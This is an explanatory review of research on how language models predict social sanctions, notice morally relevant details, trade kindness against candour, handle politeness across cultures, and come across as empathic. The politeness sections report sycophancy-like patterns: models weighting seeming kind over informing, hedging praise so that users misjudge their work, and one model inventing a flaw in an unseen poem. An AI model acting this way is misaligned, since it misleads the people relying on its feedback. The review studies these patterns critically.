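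Studies of bystanders support the raters' expectation that strangers mostly do nothing. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports a field experiment in which passengers reprimanded a norm-breaker in about 15% of cases, whether the violation was small or large. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, two groups of participants chose to do nothing about 70% and 75% of the time. The models' harshness towards strangers' misdeeds is therefore probably a real error, but the evidence on gossip is less clear.

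### Who is entitled to object

Knowing a rule and knowing who may enforce it require different information. To recognize that Mark's reply was curt, a model needs to compare it with how colleagues normally write to each other. It also has to consider each person's relationship to Mark to judge who can object. Ines can say something because he was replying to her, and their manager can because managing Mark is part of the job. If someone from another department saw the message and told Mark off, most people would find that ruder than what he wrote.

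In Molho and colleagues' diary study, people were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power than the offender, or valued the offender more. People with less power were more likely to gossip or keep their distance. More serious violations led to more gossip and avoidance but slightly less confrontation, perhaps because people feared retaliation. Someone who stays silent may therefore still strongly disapprove.

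The models in NormReact relied too heavily on the strength of the disapproval. People gradually raised their estimates of the likelihood of a sanction as observers' emotions became stronger, but several models predicted an almost certain sanction even at moderate levels of emotion, especially for distant contacts and strangers. These models seem to have treated disapproval as nearly sufficient for punishment and given too little weight to whether the observer had any business intervening.

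Rai and colleagues suggest that the training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint. This is plausible, since people write at length about confrontations but have little reason to record the times they let something pass. They also suggest that preference training may reward decisive judgements, or that safety training may encourage open condemnation. They tested only fine-tuned models, so they can't tell which stage of training is responsible.

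The error matters when people ask a model how others will react to them. If Mark asked whether his colleagues would hold his message against him, a model might predict gossip and contempt from people who had hardly noticed it. He might then avoid them or apologise needlessly.

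## Noticing what matters morally in a situation

A model could predict how Mark's colleagues will react to his message and still overlook why he sent it. Moral sensitivity, or noticing what is morally relevant, has to come before moral reasoning, because an adviser can't weigh a fact they haven't noticed. Models are good at noticing morally relevant facts when a story makes them obvious. But when Kilov and colleagues mixed those facts with irrelevant details in a 2025 study, three of the six models they tested did worse than people. A larger study from 2026 had more encouraging results, but its method could miss cases where a model left out something important.

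### What a ready-made case gives away

Suppose a researcher turns Ines's situation into a test case:

*Mark has found a fault that could delete customers' records. Ines has promised the client an early launch. Should she break her promise or put the customers at risk?*

Nobody could miss what is at stake here. The same situation might look like this in a week's worth of notes:

*The team met on Tuesday after the fire drill. Ines said the client wanted the earlier date. Everyone liked the new banner. Mark mentioned that two test accounts had come back empty after Friday's update, and that he would look into it if he had time. There was cake. On Wednesday he wrote, "Fine, do it your way." How should Ines reply?*

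Now the reader has to realise that the empty accounts may mean lost data, and that an earlier launch takes away the time Mark needs to find out. The question doesn't point to either problem, because it is only about how to word a reply. An adviser who overlooks the accounts could write a kind, tactful message that helps the faulty product reach customers.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues use the term "pre-highlighting" for the way a writer prepares the first version. The writer leaves out background and distractions such as the weather, uses words like "steal" or "lie", and ends with an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect whatever a writer mentions to be relevant, as Grice's maxim of Relation predicts, so the details in a short story largely show them what matters.

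### Models, the public and philosophers

Kilov and colleagues ran one experiment with each kind of case. The first used 12 published cases, including the well-known story of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that might save his dying wife. The second used 12 new cases with less moral vocabulary and more irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The story, which never uses the word "neglect", includes his sexual orientation, the weather and a passing train, but also three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

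Members of the public and six models answered the same questions about each case. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one mattered, recommended an action, and said what else they would want to know. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment. In each experiment, nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers.

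The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant a score β. The probability that raters prefer A's answer to B's is

1 / (1 + exp(β_B − β_A))

On a scale where the public's score is 0, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features in the published cases, so raters would prefer its list to the public's about 58% of the time. The table shows the same conversion for the other statistically significant scores.

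| Model | Preferred to the public, published cases | Preferred to the public, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini were also worse than the public at weighting features in the cluttered cases. But no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying what else it would need to know. The models mostly had trouble noticing and weighting features, and could reason adequately about what they noticed.

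The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five questions. This may be because the raters were also members of the public, who may not look for the same things in an answer as philosophers do.

Four to six people answered each published case, and the researchers compared the best of their answers with each model's first answer. They selected human answers in the second experiment too. A model that did worse than "the public" may therefore still have done better than a typical person.

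The two experiments differed in other ways besides clutter. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, the stories covered different topics, and most raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. Researchers need to compare the same case with and without clutter to isolate its effect.

### Emotional distractions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short, unrelated texts before existing moral questions. The texts described something pleasant, such as a picnic, neutral, such as getting ready for work, or unpleasant, such as a foul smell. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points.

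Less than half of that drop came from the emotion. Unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so even neutral texts must have lowered it by about 20 points for Llama. Any unrelated text seems to affect the answers of a model this small. Emotion had a much larger effect on how Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour. It was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one.

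Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce its effect, and in two of them it made the effect stronger. Qwen3 4B's written reasoning suggests one cause. After a text about an untidy roommate, the model considered that the user might be in a bad mood and how that would likely make them act, although the question was how they should act. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training data often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour.

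These results may not apply to large models. Three of the four models that received the texts had only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller in the fourth, GPT-4.1. Such influences affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, but they didn't ask people the questions they gave the models.

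Some of the instability has little to do with emotion or morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

### A test that needs no judge

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, published in July, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion than the 2025 study, although four of the five had also worked on that study. They wanted to test models on many more cases without collecting human answers, because these are expensive and survey participants increasingly use AI to produce them. Using one model to judge another is cheaper, but a good judge needs moral sensitivity, and whether models have it is what the researchers were trying to find out. They compare this to students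 marking each other's homework.

The MORPH-1K test has 1,000 cases and relies on invariance, the principle that adding something morally insignificant to a case shouldn't change which features a model considers relevant.

1. A model lists all the morally relevant features of a case. It does this three times, and the researchers merge the lists.
2. The model does the same for a version with a morally irrelevant addition. This is either one of Shaw and colleagues' texts, some extra details within the story, or an unrelated earlier conversation.
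3. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as numbers, turns the features into lists of 4,096 numbers. The researchers compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). This is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more they diverge.
4. For each feature from the original case, the researchers find the most similar feature from the altered case, then average these similarities. They repeat this in the other direction.
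5. They compare the average with a floor, which is how similar the same model's answers are for pairs of unrelated cases.

No step requires anyone to decide whether a list is good. The embedding model is also trained, but it only measures how similar two texts are, and it always gives the same result for the same pair.

The eight models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average similarities ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, well above their floors of 0.57 to 0.69. The additions changed how many features most models listed, but the researchers think this was mainly because the models divided the same content into more or fewer items. They accept that some changes could be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to detect.

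### What a stable answer can hide

The measure can detect a complete failure. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model included as a check, scored at or below the floor in several conditions. But a model could drop a single important consideration and still score well.

In one case, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its ageing relatives. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work. Suppose a model lists six features of this case, but leaves out the pressure on women once the story has some extra details. To use invented figures, the other five features might each have a match with a similarity of 0.88. The missing one would be paired with whichever remaining feature is closest, perhaps at 0.65. The average is then

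(5 × 0.88 + 0.65) / 6 = 0.84

The model left out what may be the best argument against the ritual, yet its score is within the range the researchers reported. The score in the other direction would be 0.88, because each of the five remaining features still has a match.

The floor is also easy to exceed, because it comes from unrelated stories, while two features of the same story tend to share people and a subject. Comparing two sets of answers to the same unaltered case would be more informative, since it would show how much a model's lists vary even when the case doesn't change. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, warn that two statements can have high cosine similarity but differ in detail, or low similarity but express the same concern. They therefore used a language model as a second check, which brings back the problem of models judging models.

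Even a perfectly stable list can be wrong. A model that answered "autonomy, fairness and duty" to every case would never be distracted, even though it had noticed nothing about the cases. In arguing for MORPH-1K, the researchers therefore have to assume that models identify the right features in the original cases. They base this assumption on earlier comparisons with people, which used other cases and often older models.

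Claude Opus 4.6 devised the test's themes, and GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and added details meant to be irrelevant. Both models were also tested, and they may find such material easier than stories written by people. Some of the added details also seem relevant. In the altered version of the Patel case, Anika is a nurse and her mother gives a soft sigh. Anika's job could well matter in a dispute about who should care for elderly relatives, and the sigh may show how her mother feels about the arrangement. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant, but a model that took Anika's job into account would lose marks for a reasonable answer.

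The altered cases are also still pre-highlighted. Anika's case ends by stating the choice she faces, and the prompt asks for the morally relevant features. A model could ignore a ticking clock beside a clearly stated dilemma and still miss the thin children in a story about a cat, so the 2025 and 2026 results are compatible. The newer models may do better on Ethan's case too, but MORPH-1K gives little evidence either way.

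Asking a model to list what matters in a situation may bring out considerations it would otherwise leave out. Zhu and Lazar found this using *MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote lists of points that a good analysis should cover. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers earned 68% of the available marks on a sample of 100 cases. When asked to write its own list of criteria instead, it covered 88% of the philosophers' points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 54% and 86%.

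Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know most of what matters but don't mention it when asked open-ended questions. This is plausible, but the measure may be lenient. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered slightly more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A long list is more likely to include the right point, and an adviser who mentions everything hasn't shown that they can tell what matters. Ines has asked only for help with a reply, but she needs someone to notice the empty accounts.

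### When the answer ought to change

A model that never changed its judgement would pass an invariance test, but it would be a bad adviser. Many people who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger would do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer tested whether 22 models respond to changes of this kind, using 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages.

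The researchers changed the dilemmas in three ways. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the people affected close to the decision-maker, for example by turning strangers into family. They then calculated

shift = P(break the rule | changed case) − P(break the rule | original case)

Nearly all the models broke the rule more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original cases changed about as much as the others.

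On average, the models responded most to consequences, then to suffering, then to closeness. People showed the reverse order in a survey of 132 participants that covered 20 of the dilemmas. Their willingness to break the rule rose by 12 points for closeness, 11 for suffering and 8 for consequences. The gaps between these increases are small for a survey of this size, so the order for people is uncertain.

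A model that agreed with people on the original cases didn't necessarily shift its answers as people did when the cases changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's preference in half of the original cases, but its shifts in response to closeness correlated with theirs at only 0.09. OpenHermes 2.5, an older and smaller model, matched people's preference in just 35% of the original cases, but its shifts in response to suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. These correlations are rough because each is based on at most 20 dilemmas.

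All three changes gave the models a reason to break the rule, so a model that was merely suggestible would have shifted in the same direction. Shaw and colleagues used dilemmas from the same collection and found that irrelevant texts moved models' choices by 10 to 21 points on average, at least as much as most of the relevant changes did. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models were different and Shaw and colleagues counted movement in either direction, whereas opposite shifts cancel out in Sauter and Schirmer's average. But a suggestible model could do well when the changes are relevant and fail when they are irrelevant, and a stubborn model could do the reverse. To distinguish either from a model with good judgement, researchers would have to make both kinds of change to the same cases.

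Researchers would also have to decide which changes in a situation are relevant, which is partly a moral question. A foul smell at a train station is irrelevant to whether to save hostages. The hostages' screams may be a reason to act, or they may only make more vivid what the reader already knew. Being close to someone can justify a parent's choice but not a judge's. So knowing how people's judgments shift isn't enough to determine how a model should respond.

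### Adjusting a model's sensitivity

Sauter and Schirmer also steered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to change how strongly it responded to context. For each kind of change, they subtracted the activations for the original case from those for the changed case. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to cases in which the model had become much more willing to break the rule. They then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations as it judged 32 new cases:

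h′ = h + α × s

where *h* is the activations at one layer, *s* is the pattern, and α is the strength. They also rescaled the result so that its overall size stayed the same. Positive values of α increased the shifts, while strongly negative values pushed them past zero. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points.

This kind of control could be useful because, as Sauter and Schirmer suggest, a legal system might need to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to give more weight to relationships. But a shift below zero means that the model was less willing to break the rule in the changed case than in the original one, so it still responded to the change. The procedure may therefore adjust the model's general willingness to break rules instead of its attention to context, especially since the researchers built the pattern only from shifts towards rule-breaking. They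 also tested it on just one small model.

### What a better evaluation would include

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) identifies three obstacles to testing moral competence. The first is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it. The second is moral multidimensionality, which means that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations whose relevance varies with context. The third is moral pluralism, because a system used worldwide has users with many different moral views.

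They call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) argues for using unfiltered information instead of curated scenarios, and for assessing the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

Researchers could use Ines's notes for a small test of this kind. In an adversarial version, they could make the empty accounts less prominent, or replace them with a less familiar sign of trouble, to find out when a model stops noticing. To confirm that the model's advice depends on the accounts, they could change the notes so that Mark had emptied the accounts himself as part of a test. The warning about lost data should then disappear from the advice, whereas it should stay if they removed the cake instead.

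## Choosing between kindness and candour

Even if Ines realises what the empty accounts mean, she still has to decide how to talk to Mark about them. Suppose he asks for her opinion of his testing plan, and she thinks it's poor. If she says so, he learns the truth but may feel insulted. If she praises it, he will be pleased and will go ahead with it. She could also say that it "isn't bad", which is kinder than the truth and less misleading than praise.

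Language models choose between kindness and candour well enough that readers have often preferred their replies to those of ordinary people. But instructions to be kind or informative change models' choices more than they change people's, and models hedge praise that people would give warmly. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

### How people trade off truth and kindness

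Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, explain polite remarks as a compromise between informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and coming across well. They build on the Rational Speech Act model, in which speakers choose words by anticipating what a listener will conclude from them. A speaker's total utility for a remark is

ω_inf × informational utility + ω_soc × social utility + ω_pres × presentational utility − cost

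Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the speaker's real opinion. Social utility is how good the listener will think the work is. Presentational utility depends on how likely the listener is to believe that the speaker has a particular balance, φ (phi), between informing and pleasing. φ runs from 0, for a speaker who only wants to please, to 1, for one who only wants to inform. Each ω is the weight the speaker gives to a goal, and the cost term rises with the number of words.

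The simplest version, the first-order speaker, ignores appearances and costs nothing to run through by hand. Suppose a friend has baked a cake that you think deserves one star out of five. If we leave out the cost of words, the utility of a remark is

φ × ln P(1 star | remark) + (1 − φ) × expected stars

where P is the probability that your friend infers your real rating, and the expected stars are the average rating your friend would infer. The table uses invented values for both.

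| Remark | P(1 star) | Expected stars | Utility at φ = 0.9 | Utility at φ = 0.5 | Utility at φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | **−0.08** | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.3 | −0.85 | **0.55** | 1.60 |
| "Amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | −3.66 | 0.10 | **2.92** |

For example, "not amazing" at φ = 0.5 scores 0.5 × ln 0.30 + 0.5 × 2.3 = −0.60 + 1.15 = 0.55. The best choice is "terrible" for a speaker who mainly wants to inform, "amazing" for one who mainly wants to please, and "not amazing" for one who wants both equally.

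With these values, that last preference for "not amazing" holds only if φ is between about 0.42 and 0.53, and even a small penalty for the extra word would make "terrible" the better choice at 0.5. Yet people often make such indirect remarks.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by proposing that speakers also care about how they seem. If you call the cake amazing, your friend may suspect that you're just being nice, while calling it terrible clearly isn't an attempt to be nice. "It wasn't terrible" is too lukewarm for flattery and too vague for a speaker who only wants to inform, so your friend will probably conclude that you care about being both kind and informative. A second-order speaker anticipates this conclusion, and for them φ is the balance between these goals that they want the listener to see, which may differ from their actual balance.

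To test this, the researchers asked 202 people in the United States about situations such as Bob reciting a poem and asking Ann how it was. Participants knew how many hearts Ann would give the poem, from zero to three, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They chose her answer from eight remarks, which combined "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann would give the poem no hearts but wanted to be both informative and kind, people favoured remarks such as "it wasn't terrible". The researchers compared seven versions of the model, and only the one with all three utilities reproduced this preference.

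| Ann's goal | Informational weight | Social weight | Presentational weight | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The presentational weight is the largest in every row, although the instructions included nothing about appearances. The kind goal and the combined goal have almost the same estimates of φ and differ mainly in the social weight, so φ alone is an incomplete measure of how kind a speaker is.

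People may also be polite out of habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* proposes a model in which speakers combine this kind of calculation with what their community usually says. Ines may write "no worries if not" simply because everyone in her office does.

### The same trade-off in language models

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same situations and eight remarks, with one to five stars instead of hearts. They then estimated the weights and the φ that best explained each model's choices.

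Without an explicit goal, the models leaned towards informing. Prompting them to be informative raised φ sharply, and prompting them to make someone feel good lowered it sharply. People's φ moved only between 0.36 and 0.49. A user who asks a model for gentle feedback may therefore get less of the truth than a person trying to be gentle would give.

The comparison isn't exact. Yoon and colleagues' participants predicted what Ann would say, while some of the models' prompts made the model the speaker. The human estimates also combine the choices of 202 people, which may have averaged out some large individual shifts.

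When told to make someone feel good, the models also put a high weight on seeming kind but low weights on informing the listener and on actually pleasing them. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy would look like this. They haven't yet checked the prediction on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a better test than using models that were only told to please.

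Models that reasoned before answering seemed to be blunter. Their default φ was about 0.23 higher at low reasoning effort than without reasoning, and about 0.21 higher at medium effort. But for Google and OpenAI, the researchers compared different models (Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning against Gemini 2.5 Flash with it, and GPT-4o against o4-mini), so other differences between the models could explain the increase. The researchers compared low and medium effort within the same model and found practically the same φ.

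Murthy and colleagues also followed two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through preference training, using two sets of preference data and two training methods, for eight combinations in all. The weights on informing and pleasing changed most in the first quarter of training. Data designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions increased the weight on informing, while data that emphasised harmlessness increased the weight on pleasing.

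The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, and the difference remained after both were trained on the same data. The researchers suggest that the text used in the original training has a lasting effect. But the developers had already fine-tuned both models, so the difference could also have arisen at that stage.

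These estimates are rough. On answers not used for fitting, the fitted values had an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly chosen values. Murthy and colleagues also tried to extend the method to remarks that models wrote themselves, but small models had trouble producing alternatives covering the whole range from terrible to amazing.

### Building rapport and keeping a distance

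In real conversation, people can choose from far more than eight remarks. The classic account of their options is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 politeness theory. As *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises it, requests and criticism can threaten a person's "face", or public self-image. How speakers deal with the threat depends on who has more power, how well they know each other, and how much they are asking.

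Positive politeness affirms the listener, for instance by complimenting them or showing interest. Ines might tell Mark, "You always catch things the rest of us miss. What's worrying you?" Negative politeness avoids imposing on the listener, usually through hedges and indirectness, as in "Sorry to bother you, but might you have a minute to talk about the date?" Neither is better in itself. She could also go "off record" by hinting that the testing week looks short, or "bald on record" by telling him to say what's wrong.

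In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) looked at which of these strategies models use. They began with Yoon and colleagues' eight remarks, where the rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o but only 0.11 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B, like people, preferred "wasn't terrible" for a hopeless performance when the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative.

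People spread their answers over several remarks, while the models mostly gave the same one each time. Varying the speaker's background and occupation in the prompt made little difference. In the cake example, a first-order speaker with a φ of 0.5 and a softmax parameter of 5 would say "not amazing" 54% of the time, "terrible" 40% and "amazing" 6%. A model that always says "not amazing" would vary less than this speaker.

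The models also softened criticism when they had no reason to. When Ann only wanted to be informative about a poor performance, people often chose "it was bad", while models sometimes chose something milder. The size of this problem depends on the measure. Llama 3.3 70B's choices had an ordinary correlation with people's of 0.92 for the combined goal and 0.70 for the informative one. Rank correlation reverses the order, giving 0.64 for the combined goal and 0.77 for the informative one. Ordinary correlation is probably the better guide, because rank correlation gives the order of rarely chosen remarks as much weight as the order of popular ones.

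### Replies in their own words

In a second experiment, 156 people in the United States and Britain wrote their own replies to the same situations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B also wrote replies, under instructions to be as brief as possible. Another 156 people then compared a human reply with a model's and chose the one they preferred.

Participants chose the model's reply in 66% of trials. The figure was highest (72%) when the goal was to be informative and lowest (about 58%) when the situation specified no goal. People who ask a chatbot for its opinion often don't specify a goal either, so the lower figure may be closer to the rate in everyday use.

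The models did best at being informative, even though they had softened their criticism in the first experiment. A writer can soften a criticism and still make it, but this is hard with only eight remarks to choose from. In one situation, a poem deserved no hearts and the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative. A person wrote that the poet was talented and that more effort would make the poem superb. A model praised the poet's effort but added that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement".

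The model's reply seems more useful, but the situation included only a rating and no poem, so the model made up the problem with the rhythm. The evaluators may have rewarded detail that would be useless or even harmful to a real poet.

Zhao and Hawkins then labelled the politeness strategies in the replies. People and models both used more positive politeness as the ratings rose. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedging, while the models kept hedging. When the goal was to be informative about a poem that deserved two hearts out of three, one person wrote that it had "merit" and was "pretty good". One model's reply was positive about most of the poem but mentioned "room for improvement in a few places".

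Some of this hedging may be accurate, since a poem with two hearts out of three does have room for improvement and the speaker was supposed to be informative. The choice of strategy also differed little overall between people and models, and depended far more on the speaker's goal and the quality of the performance. On a measure that is 0 when two mixtures of strategies are identical, the difference was 0.023 between people and models, 0.180 between replies with an informative goal and those with a kind goal, and 0.286 between replies to the worst performances and those to the best.

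The labels are partly a matter of opinion. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, a master's thesis based on the same experiments, reports that the two models that did the initial labelling chose the same set of strategies only 39.8% of the time. The researchers checked and corrected the labels by hand, which was sensible because models can mistake a hedge for politeness. Experts in *T-FIX* (2025) found that a model reliably recognised obvious signs such as "please" and "thank you" but read too much politeness into phrases such as "I think" and "maybe".

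### When a difference becomes a deficit

If readers prefer the models' replies, it isn't obvious that the models should write more like people. Zhao calls the findings "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and suggests that users may expect an AI system to keep some distance. A chatbot might seem presumptuous if it responded to every decent poem the way a close friend would.

But the evaluators in Zhao and Hawkins's study already knew how good the performance was, so no reply could mislead them. The person who asks for feedback doesn't know this. Suppose people describe 60% of mediocre work as "fairly good", but only 10% of good work. If your essay was equally likely to be mediocre or good, and a colleague calls it "fairly good", the probability that it is mediocre rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. If a model instead says "fairly good" about 60% of all work, whatever its quality, the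 probability stays at 50%. If you interpret the model as you would a colleague, you will be far too pessimistic about your essay.

Zhao gives the example of a model that calls an analysis "reasonably sound". The reader can't tell whether the analysis has weaknesses or the model always phrases its approval this way. People may get used to a model's habits, but Zhao suggests correcting for them takes some effort. Users who switch between models would presumably have to learn each one's habits.

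Other kinds of hedging are useful. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) counts hedging as a good sign in a disagreement, because it shows the speaker accepts that they may be missing something. It gives no credit for filler that doesn't express any doubt. By this standard, a model should say so if it isn't sure whether Mark is angry, but it has no reason to call his plan "mostly reasonable" if it has found nothing wrong with it.

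How candid a reply should be also depends on what the conversation is for. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) defines an honest contribution as one that gives the listener reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in the conversation's accepted purpose. Someone who asks about the cake at a birthday party may mostly want to share a pleasant moment, and a warm answer helps them do that. If the baker asks before entering the cake in a competition, the same answer could betray their trust. Models often have to guess the purpose from very little context, which may be why they hedge.

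The evaluators' preference is therefore weak evidence that the models' replies achieve their goal, though it is good evidence that they sound pleasant. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators ignored the rating and the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict which replies people would prefer, it was right only about 54% of the time, so it remains unclear what the evaluators liked. A better test would be to show people the replies without the ratings and ask them to guess how good the performance was. If they guessed too low after reading a model's praise, the model's hedging would be a fault even if people liked it.

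### Newer models and other languages

Zhao's 2026 thesis uses the same models as the original study, so it doesn't show whether current models still hedge their praise. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a related habit in a group of models that included the newer Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. In their game, the player is a human resources officer who solves problems by email. One task is to refuse a new engineer's request for a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job.

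In a set of more than 600 emails, the ones written by models were mostly formal and empathetic, while the ones written by people varied much more. Not all of that variety is a strength, since some of the curt emails came from players who were annoyed after failing repeatedly.

The models' narrower range can still be a limitation. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen 3 30B to rewrite emails with as little empathy and formality as possible, it failed until they showed it examples written by people. A blunt email is sometimes appropriate, for instance when a customer's polite complaints have had no effect.

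Kimi K2 passed 54% of its attempts at the game and Qwen 3 passed 48%, compared with 23.5% for people. But another model, GPT-4o, played the recipients and judged the results, and real employees might have judged the emails differently.

The researchers also distinguish tact from warmth. They consider an email tactful if it says no more than it needs to, because extra remarks can cause trouble later. Offering the disappointed engineer noise-cancelling headphones is warm but not very tactful. Weaker models favourably judged emails that reminded him how much better his new job paid. Stronger models judged this unfavourably, as did the researchers, who found it passive-aggressive. More capable models may therefore be better at recognising tact, but that doesn't mean they can write tactful emails.

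All these studies used English. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean their offers and refusals literally. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would know to insist on paying.

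The researchers wrote 450 such situations and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. When the situation called for directness, 76% to 93% of the models' replies met Persian expectations. When it called for taarof, no model exceeded 42%. Native Persian speakers scored 81.8% on the taarof situations, and people with no Iranian background scored 42.3%, about the same as the best model. Each human group had only 11 members, but the difference between the groups is large.

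An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were right for the situation, so a general measure of politeness would not have revealed the problem. Typical mistakes were accepting an offer immediately or making a request too directly. The models in Zhao and Hawkins's study hedged too much in English, whereas these models were too direct for Iran. Telling models to be more direct, or more polite, would therefore correct one error and worsen the other.

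The models were better at taarof than their English replies suggested. Translating the situations into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. In English, removing the statement that the scene took place in Iran hardly affected the larger models, so they had apparently made little use of it. Someone who asks one of these models in English how to answer an Iranian taxi driver may get worse advice than someone who asks in Persian.

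## Giving support that people find empathic

Suppose Mark explains to a colleague that he was curt because his father is in hospital. The colleague might understand that Mark is frightened, feel some of the fear too, want things to go well for him, or say something comforting. People call all four responses empathy, but they don't always occur together. A con artist can understand a victim's fear without caring about it, a nurse can care about a patient without sharing the patient's panic, and a printed sympathy card can contain comforting words even though its printer felt no concern for the recipient.

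People rating a reply can judge only how it comes across, and *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* shows how far this can be from the writer's state of mind. In its first experiment, 641 people read advice to a friend facing a breakup, written by people or by GPT-4. They rated how much the author seemed to detect the friend's feelings, share them, and want to engage with the friend. GPT-4 scored higher than human writers on detecting feelings (4.08 out of 5, against 3.56) and on wanting to engage (4.23 against 3.92). Scores for sharing feelings did not differ reliably.

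GPT-4's texts scored 4.13 for motivation even among participants who believed they were reading AI advice, while the human texts scored 3.96 among participants who believed they were reading human advice. Few people would say on reflection that GPT-4 cared more about the friend, so the scores must largely reflect GPT-4's wording.

### The same conversations, continued by people and by models

*HEART* (2026), a study by researchers at three universities and the healthcare AI company Hippocratic AI, used 300 conversations between a person in difficulty and a supporter. The researchers cut off each conversation before one of the supporter's replies. For each conversation, three people from a pool of 12 crowd workers and clinicians wrote their own versions of the next reply in one to three sentences, as did each model. Raters then compared replies in pairs without knowing who had written them.

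The raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. These figures cover both weak and strong models. GPT-5 ranked first overall with an Elo rating of 1,612, while the human entry had 1,510, GPT-4o 1,496 and Llama 3.1 70B 1,385. The human entry is a high standard because the researchers used the best of the three human replies for each conversation. Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second, which is a reason to repeat the study independently.

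GPT-5 did poorly in FACET's dialogues but ranked first in HEART, which told every model to acknowledge feelings and keep its reply to three sentences. This suggests that GPT-5 can write good supportive replies when instructed to, though the two tests also used different conversations and judges.

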